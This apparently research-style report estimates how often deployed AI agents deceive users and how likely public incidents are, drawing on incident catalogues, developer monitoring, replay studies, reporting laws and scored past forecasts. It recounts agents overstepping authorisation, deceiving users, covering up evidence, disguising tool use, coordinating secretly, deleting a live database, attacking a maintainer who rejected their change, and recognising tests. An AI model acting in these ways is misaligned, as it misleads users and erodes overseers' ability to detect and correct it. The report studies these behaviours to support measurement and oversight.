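Shaffer Shane and colleagues produced the largest count of possible deception in ordinary use. They included scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what developers or users want, and "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be disobedient or covert without being both.

Researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word associated with scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from its text and images. To pass, a post had to score at least 5 out of 9, which meant that the evidence was clear and that scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than a mundane one.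 The researchers instructed Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. 895 posts passed, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms, which matters because fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts passed. If Claude had wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 367 of the 895 that passed, or 41%, would be false alarms.

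Most of the 698 incidents were also borderline, with 516 scoring exactly 5, 152 scoring 6, and only 30 scoring 7 or more. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent acted openly, but the post was hostile, and this may well be the most worrying case in the collection.

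The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that models may have misbehaved more often or people may have used agents more, but they accept that users may simply have become better at posting good evidence.

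The centre has continued the count as its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by AISI. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up 93.67% from June, which implies 158 in June. The OECD monitor has one entry for the same news, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so more than 300 incidents appear in its database as one.

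The observatory recorded about ten incidents a day both in the 32 days to 12 March (319 in total) and in July (306). Unless it changed its method in between, July's near-doubling only brought the count back to its late-winter level. A forecaster in March who had extended the 4.9-fold growth would have predicted about 2,000 incidents for July.

The observatory's total is also unclear. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, whereas *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives 1,664 as the total tracked by August. That is about 2,100 a year if the count started in October 2025, or about 2,900 if it covers only January to July 2026. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, and the observatory believes its figures are too low because they depend on people posting about incidents on X. A nurse or an accountant whose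 chatbot misreports its work is much less likely than a developer to appear in the data.

### The Agent Incident Registry and METR's list

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, present a catalogue with stricter rules on sources. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record has a working link and a supporting quotation. A second person checked all 487 but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

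The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In 285 records, researchers disclosed a weakness or showed that an attack was possible, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 92 records are safety failures without an attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm.

Cases in which a model deceived someone on its own are most likely to be among those 92 failures. But 44 of the failures involved self-driving cars or other physical machines that don't use generative AI, and in another ten the agent wasn't the one that acted. That leaves 38 cases, over more than four years, in which a generative AI agent caused a failure by itself. The registry has no count of how many of these involved deception, so a forecaster would have to read all 38 to find out. Its labels can't be used instead, because one category covers people who rely too much on "deceptive or incorrect" output.

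Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates because its contents depend on who publishes. One security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records, or 31% excluding those 75. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

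METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller list but measures deception directly. It contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

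METR compiled these 44 cases from three sources rather than sampling ordinary use. It took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, so nearly half the list comes from one company's disclosures. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use, but it collected the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is about agents used inside AI companies. A case involving a developer's own staff shows that a model can deceive in real work, but it doesn't count as deception of a customer.

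### Rates that developers measure

These collections don't include the number of conversations in which deception might have occurred, but developers could in principle provide it. The two main ways to measure it are to run an automated monitor on real use and to replay old conversations with a new model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's replay method. Researchers take recent conversations from real users, remove the last response and have an unreleased model write a new one. They use automated checks to find misbehaviour in the new responses and estimate how common each kind will be after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic to see whether the estimates were right.

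The public results so far provide little evidence of how often models deceive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card applies the method to disallowed content. For GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed traffic supplied a handful of examples of misbehaviour, such as the altered research draft, but these don't establish a rate. The method also has a weakness when used on coding agents. If the new model writes only the last response, it is reporting on an older model's work, and it may be more or less honest about its own.

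Anthropic reported that its automated monitor found cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of the final version of Claude Mythos Preview in Claude Code, the company's coding product. This rate is especially useful to forecasters because they can multiply it by the amount of use. But it counts only the cover-ups the monitor recognised, and it leaves out other deception, such as an agent falsely reporting that it ran a test without then hiding the evidence.

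Other published figures can't be turned into a rate for deployed models. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of the same model, reports that deception-related behaviour fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Without the earlier level, this could mean a fall from 10% to just under 5%, or from one in a million to just under one in two million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs and Astra did so in none. The test was designed to provoke overreach, so these percentages don't show how often it happens in deployment. Transformer reports that Astra often recognises when it is being tested, which makes its score of zero less reassuring.

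OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools outside the company for signs of misalignment. If other developers do the same, they will find cases they would have missed in 2025, so the number of known cases could rise even if models become more honest.

### Yearly rates under loose and strict definitions

Under a loose definition, a case counts if a user publishes credible evidence that a deployed model misled them about its own actions. There are many such cases each year. If only 1% of the 698 incidents collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues were genuine deception by a deployed model, there would still be seven cases in five months, or about 17 a year. If 10% were genuine, there would be about 170 a year. The evidence isn't enough to tell which rate is closer, but at either one the chance of a year without a case is negligible, so a yes-or-no question with this definition is hardly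 worth asking.

A strict definition also requires that the deception happened in ordinary use of a public product, that people outside the company have access to the full logs, and that independent reviewers agree that the model had contrary information and that the falsehood served a goal. None of the public-product cases in the table clearly meets all three requirements. The Gemini case comes closest because of the reasoning trace, but the evidence is a user's post rather than a full log.

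The table below shows how much the strict rate depends on one or two doubtful cases. It uses the Jeffreys prior and treats 2025 and 2026 as two years of evidence.

| Cases accepted in two years | Estimated rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 64% |

The first row is the starting point for a forecaster who applies the question's wording strictly. The other two are for a forecaster who would accept a screenshot of a reasoning trace as sufficient evidence. All three rows are based on calendar years, so they don't account for growing use or better monitoring.

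Laws also offer strict definitions, but their criteria differ. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a model that lies to a user without causing such harm would not count. California's clause on models that deceive their developers covers deception without harm. New York has adopted the same wording, replacing an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

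California's clause does not require the model to be on sale, so the Hugging Face attack might qualify if the agents' secret coordination counts as a deceptive technique against OpenAI, the test was not designed to elicit it, and it showed the increased risk that the clause requires. There would then be one case in two years under the legal definition and none under a definition limited to deployed models.

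A count of zero under the California law would also be weak evidence that nothing had happened. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying case to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the state does not have to tell the public. Developers also can't report cases they don't notice, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect such behaviour has not kept pace with what the models can do.

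## From a rare behaviour to a public case within a year

Counts of public cases leave out every deception that nobody noticed or published. A forecaster can allow for these by starting from the amount of use and estimating how many cases come to light. The calculation needs four numbers:

- N, the number of uses in the year
- p, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in one use
- d, the chance that someone notices when it does
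- r, the chance that a noticed case becomes public with enough evidence to count

The expected number of public cases in a year is their product:

λ = N · p · d · r

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people give AI agents a billion tasks in a year and the agents deceive their users in 1 task out of 100,000. That makes 10,000 deceptions. If someone notices 1 in 100 of them, and 1 in 100 of those becomes public with good evidence, the expected number of public cases is one, and the Poisson formula gives a 63% chance of at least one. If only 1 in 1,000 of the noticed cases becomes public, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance falls to just under 10%, even though the agents deceive users just as often.

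If developers halve p, but better monitoring raises d from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, λ still rises from 1 to 2.5, and the chance of a public case rises from 63% to 92%.

A tenfold error in any of the four numbers has the same effect on λ, so the least certain ones matter most. Developers can sometimes estimate p to within a factor of two. Forecasters mostly have to guess d and r, and values from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 seem possible for either. If r is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, averaging the chance of a public case under each value gives 36%.

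Multiplying averages can also mislead, because people are more likely to notice and publish serious deception. Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 deceptions are trivial and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a public case, while the other ten are serious and each has a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of public cases is then about 1.1, nearly all of it from the ten serious deceptions. The forecast therefore depends on how often models deceive people about something important, which is harder to measure than how often they deceive at all.

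N and p also have to use the same unit. If an agent writes 50 messages during a task and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being deceptive, about 1 task in 2,000 will include a deceptive message.

### Extrapolating from small tests

The obvious way to estimate p before release is to run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs, but rare behaviours require a very large number of runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about ten million runs.

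Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to learn from much smaller tests, including tests in which nothing goes wrong. A single response either shows a behaviour or doesn't. But every prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show the behaviour, and this can be above zero even if the first hundred responses are harmless. The method has three steps:

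1. Measure the elicitation probability q of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log q), which spreads out the small values.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts.

With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score belongs to roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt. Extending the line gives an estimate of the score of a one-in-100,000 prompt, which the model will probably receive by the time people have sent it 100,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

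Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

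They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and may act differently as an agent. None of the experiments covered a model misreporting its own work.

The chain needs the chance of the behaviour across all uses rather than the probability for the single worst prompt. The closest figure in the study is the chance of at least one bad response when every prompt gets one response. If the prompts' elicitation probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, this is:

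1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Forecasts of this quantity from 1,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. If p were wrong by that much in either direction, an expected count of one public case could become anything from 0.05 to 20, and the chance of at least one case could range from 5% to nearly 100%.

Later work has made the first step easier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

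Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers they had to generate by altering the model's internal activity so that the model was less safe, sampling from the altered model, and then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

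In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours from a model's answers alone. They break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 1 answer in 10 passes a low threshold of severity, 1 in 10 of those passes a higher one, and 1 in 10 of those passes the highest, the probability of the worst behaviour is 1 in 1,000. They estimated such probabilities with as few as 200 runs. But they tested only for extremely long or repetitive answers, and they generated the prompts mathematically rather than taking them from users. They warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

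Researchers also try to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour, which could show investigators what to look for. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which generates responses until enough show the behaviour and then trains the model on those. The baseline needs genuine examples to start from, which are hard to get when a behaviour is very rare.

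### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's replay method, an unreleased model rewrites the last response in recent conversations. The method needs no extrapolation if the behaviour is common enough to appear in the replays. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a study of about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

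*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports more mixed results in detail. It compares the replays with older tests that reuse prompts known to have caused misbehaviour. Among types of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7.

For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were hardly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is most useful. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. The researchers did fix them before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved the method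 after the model's release.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", an arguably deceptive behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers think most of this error came from differences between the replay system and the real product, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

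At the actual rate, a billion responses would include about 350,000 cases of calculator hacking. OpenAI disclosed the behaviour as a rate, without logs that outsiders could check, so under a strict definition none of these would count as public cases.

The replays also can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times in every billion queries, and Angell and colleagues say people query language models billions of times a day.

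The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Many of the public cases of possible deception involve agents, which are harder to replay because they use tools that could delete real files or send real messages. In a separate experiment on 120,000 tasks by OpenAI's own staff, a second model therefore imitated the tools. A third model, given the task of distinguishing real transcripts from simulated ones, picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The simulation is realistic by that measure, but OpenAI has not yet shown that it can forecast what agents do for customers.

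Outsiders can try a weaker version with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses this approach as a way for governments and independent researchers to study how models behave in realistic conditions. In OpenAI's tests, estimates from replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time.

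### Where the chain breaks

The formula treats every use as an independent trial with the same p, but one change to a model can affect millions of conversations at once. Ezell and colleagues describe a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. After the change, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects.

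Clustering lowers the chance of a case in any one year, as it does for other events. In the invented example of a billion tasks, suppose that agents deceive no one in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth a faulty release deceives users in 1 task out of 10,000. The long-run average is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of public cases is still one a year. But the chance of at least one in any given year is only 10%, because the ten expected cases all fall in the same year. The first report may also prompt other users to check their logs, which would raise d for the rest of the cluster.

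p can also change between releases. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Adjustments to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. A forecaster who measures p in the week of release therefore can't assume it will hold for the year.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. In tests for scheming, the model's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but if a model deceives a tenth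 as often when it suspects a test, a forecaster who takes p from that test will expect one public case when they should expect ten.

Replays largely avoid this problem, but neither replays nor small tests can include prompts that nobody has written yet. Small differences in wording can greatly change how a model responds. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% when they asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

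Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues on real prompts labelled as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst among 2,050 and were too low by a factor of about 60. That extrapolation was only about eightfold, far less than the step from a laboratory test to a year of public use.

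Schwarzer and Niekum explain that forecasts made by extending a line fitted to test results fail when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none of that kind, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. No method of fitting the line can fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that its riskiest responses follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The method could improve forecasts for a commercial model only if its developer trained the model this way.

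The mix of prompts seems to matter less when one model replaces a similar one. OpenAI's researchers estimated that if they had simulated the product perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They caution that this may not hold for a model with substantially new abilities, because people would use it for different things.

### What reporting laws and outside evaluators could change in 2027

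Three laws could affect how many cases developers look for and report. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Whether it becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems; the EU's AI Office for the most capable general-purpose models | No duty to publish |
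| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Individual reports are exempt from public records requests; the office produces an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish |

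For high-risk systems, Sidhu and colleagues list European reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. None of the three laws would normally require anyone to report a coding agent that lies about having saved a file, so the laws will do little to increase the number of everyday deceptions that become public.

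The laws could still raise d, because a developer that must report an incident within days has a reason to monitor its models and keep logs. They could raise r a little too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state can share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and each additional reader makes a public hearing or a leak somewhat more likely. The bill text hosted by Sidley, a law firm, also lets members of the public report incidents, so the state may hear of cases that a developer missed or chose not to report.

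Even a leaked report might not settle a strict forecasting question, because the statute doesn't list the model's logs among the things a report must include. As reproduced by Counsel Stack, it requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's anonymised summary could confirm that a developer reported a case of deception without identifying the developer or model. Most incidents from 2027 would also not appear in a summary until 2028.

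A question that counts confidential reports to the state would have a much higher r than one that requires public evidence, because developers must report every qualifying case they find. But few people outside government could check the answer.

Outside evaluators could have more effect on the public count. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let them work inside the companies, where they may be able to read logs that outsiders can't otherwise see. How much this raises r will depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

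If evaluators check a random million of the billion tasks in the example and recognise half of the deceptions in them, they would expect to find five. If they can publish one in ten of those, the expected number of public cases rises by 0.5, and the chance of at least one public case rises from 63% to 78%. If their contracts let the developer block publication, and it always does, the chance stays at 63%.

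## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters can test their methods against earlier forecasts of AI incidents, but few exist. Most scored forecasts about AI concern what models can do or how a developer rates the danger of its own models, and a forecaster can be right about both but wrong about incidents.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast on the website AI Digest where AI would stand a year later. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with AI Digest, describes the forecasters as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would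 lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

People with these views mostly didn't exaggerate AI's progress on the five benchmarks in the survey, though they might have been expected to. The median forecast was almost exactly right for machine-learning research problems (1.1 against an actual score of 1.13 on RE-Bench) and for hard mathematics (40% against 40.7% on FrontierMath). It was too high for programming (88% against 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified) and too low for computer use (60% against 72.6% on OSWorld).

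The largest error was on Cybench, the set of security exercises. The best score was 35% when people made their forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. A few dozen people had written down their reasons, and Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in them. Some people argued that the exercises were hard but didn't extend the trend in past scores. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

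AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, which at the time ran from low to critical in four areas.

| OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Did it rise in 2025? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
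| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Not scored: OpenAI removed the category | |

Epoch AI treats the first two forecasts as correct because they were above 50%, which is generous, since a forecaster who says 60% expects the event not to happen 40% of the time. The average Brier score for the three scored questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. But three questions are too few to show that the forecasters did badly. If their probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of all three ratings rising.

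The biological and chemical rating could rise if a model either helped an expert develop a novel threat or gave people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known kind of threat. Many forecasters doubted that models would help experts develop novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also underestimated how much models would help people with basic training, and that help was enough to raise the rating.

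Epoch AI describes this half of the survey as covering real-world impacts such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, but none of its questions was about whether such an event would happen. OpenAI can raise a model's cyber rating without any attack having occurred, and criminals can use a model with a low rating. A forecaster who knew in December 2024 that Cybench scores would reach 82% could not have inferred that the number of AI-assisted attacks in Miessler's ledger would rise from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025, or that none of 2025's billion-dollar attacks would depend on AI.

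The forecasters overestimated how reluctant developers would be to publish a high score. The same doubts about disclosure may be more justified for incidents. Publishing a high score advertises the model, and a developer gains much less by announcing that its model deceived a customer.

The question about revenue is probably more useful to someone forecasting incidents, because revenue is a rough guide to how much people use AI. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion, which means revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year. Many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. If use grew as fast as revenue, someone who tripled an incident rate to account for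 growing use would have set it more than a third too low.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey, though she expected only $17 billion in revenue. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the survey covered five benchmarks, four risk ratings, revenue, and how many Americans name technology as the country's biggest problem. None of these questions was about incidents, so a high ranking is not evidence of skill at forecasting them.

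The 2026 edition doesn't appear to fill the gap. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists its subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Cotra separately forecast a 0.5% chance that in 2026 AI systems will escape human control so completely that even the American military couldn't stop them. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score will be 0.000025. A forecast of 2% would score 0.0004, which is almost as good, so the outcome will be weak evidence of which number was better.

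### The questions from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is the other large source of resolved forecasts. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

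Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, experts gave a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. The Olympiad result surprised them most. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so their record doesn't support raising technology forecasts in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

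Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, none of which happened.

A short record of rare incidents tends to favour the no-change rule. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% probability. Someone who answers 5% to each question is perfectly calibrated, but there is a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case someone who answered 0% every time gets a better score. If even one event happens, the 5% forecaster scores better. The median of the participants' forecasts did better than most individuals, and there is weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, so combining several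 people's forecasts is an easy way to improve accuracy.

The Institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to learn whose views on long-run risks, such as human extinction, deserve the most trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about those risks were all close to zero. Forecasting benchmarks and hydrogen prices may take a different skill from judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. There is no direct test yet, because the panel forecasts of major AI risks that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2026 have not resolved.

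### The first "real" AI safety incident

Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, made one of the few prominent forecasts of an actual incident. In his December 2024 *Forbes* column, he predicted that 2025 would bring "the first real AI safety incident". Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* reproduces his description of such an incident, in which an AI system acts against human interests and outside human control. For example, a model might secretly copy itself to another server or hide its abilities during a test. He thought the incident would most likely harm nobody.

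A year later, Toews (2025) marked the prediction wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. He decided that the Chinese espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work didn't count, because the hackers had set Claude's goals. As far as he knew, nobody had publicly reported a system that acted on its own goals in conflict with what its users wanted.

Toews's verdict is fair, but another judge could have decided that his forecast came true. In November 2025, Gemini apparently planned to hide where it had got some personal information. The only evidence was a user's post and the stakes were trivial, but Toews had not required any harm, so the incident might have counted. His verdict is easier to trust than most self-assessments because he ruled against himself.

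The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is much closer to what Toews had described, but it happened after the year his forecast covered, so the forecast still counts as a miss. An insurer who had used it to price a 2025 policy would have charged for a loss that happened in 2026.

Toews gave no probability, but the Manifold market stood at 48% in late April 2025 and 40% at the end of October. The market's rules made Toews the judge, so traders were betting on his opinion as well as on events. One trader wrote that they would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and the verdict didn't depend on Toews.

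The same trader then set up a stricter Manifold market listing possible AI safety incidents in 2025. A copy from 24 May shows a 47% chance of a serious incident directly attributed to misaligned agent behaviour, and a 46% chance of a cybersecurity incident with the same cause. "Serious" meant a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, excluding damage to test equipment. For both questions, someone had to demonstrate unambiguously that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals that neither users nor developers intended.

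Toews's version would have counted a harmless incident, so it should have been much more likely than the strict one, but the two prices were almost the same. They are consistent only if nearly any incident that satisfied Toews would also have caused serious harm and left clear proof of malice. The market had 27 traders using play money, so nobody may have had a reason to correct the price.

Both strict questions should resolve No. The closest case was in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Deleting important data in a live system counted as a cybersecurity incident under the rules, but nobody has shown that the agent meant to cause harm, and carelessness explains the deletion at least as well as intent does.

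### Questions about large losses

Forecasters gave much lower probabilities to questions about AI-driven disasters. On dschwarz and will_aldred's Metaculus question about a disaster of more than $1 billion before 2025, the final forecast from 84 people was 0.5%, and the answer was No. They had been less sure earlier, and the community scored 95.1 on Metaculus' baseline scale, the same as a constant forecast of about 3% would have earned. On that scale, a constant 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100.

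dschwarz and will_aldred's question about the theft of intellectual property worth more than $10 million stood at 5% in October 2024, and their third question, about an AI attack on voting systems, stood at 1% in the same copy. Both should also have resolved No, since Miessler's ledger contains no attack from 2023 or 2024 in which AI itself carried out any part of the attack.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about state-backed attacks on infrastructure also resolved No. The 67 people who answered it made 327 forecasts and ended at a probability of 4%.

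Manifold's market on an AI-caused incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths had higher prices. In July 2025, the price implied a 15% chance of an incident by the end of the year. By 30 October, the prices implied an 8% chance by the end of 2025 and a 25% chance by the end of 2026. An 8% chance over the last two months of 2025 is equivalent to about 39% a year. But if 2025 ended without an incident, the two October prices implied only an 18% chance for all of 2026.

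The mismatch may be partly because some traders thought a qualifying incident had already happened, as two of them claimed in the comments. Traders may also have had little incentive to correct the odds, since someone who thinks an 8% chance should be 2% has to tie up a lot of play money for a small profit.

No incident in 2025 clearly met the criteria, so the answer for that year should be No. For 2026, the Binance theft was easily large enough, but it is unclear whether it could have happened without AI. If the market's author considers it borderline and nothing clearer happens, the rules cancel all bets on 2026.

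The table below lists the seven incident questions that have a usable forecast and a reasonably clear answer. Where a Manifold price changed, the table shows the earliest figure given above. The 4% and the 0.5% are final forecasts.

| Event | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First real AI safety incident in 2025 | 48% | No, according to Toews | 0.230 |
| Serious incident from a misaligned agent in 2025 | 47% | Should be No | 0.221 |
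| Cybersecurity incident from a misaligned agent in 2025 | 46% | Should be No | 0.212 |
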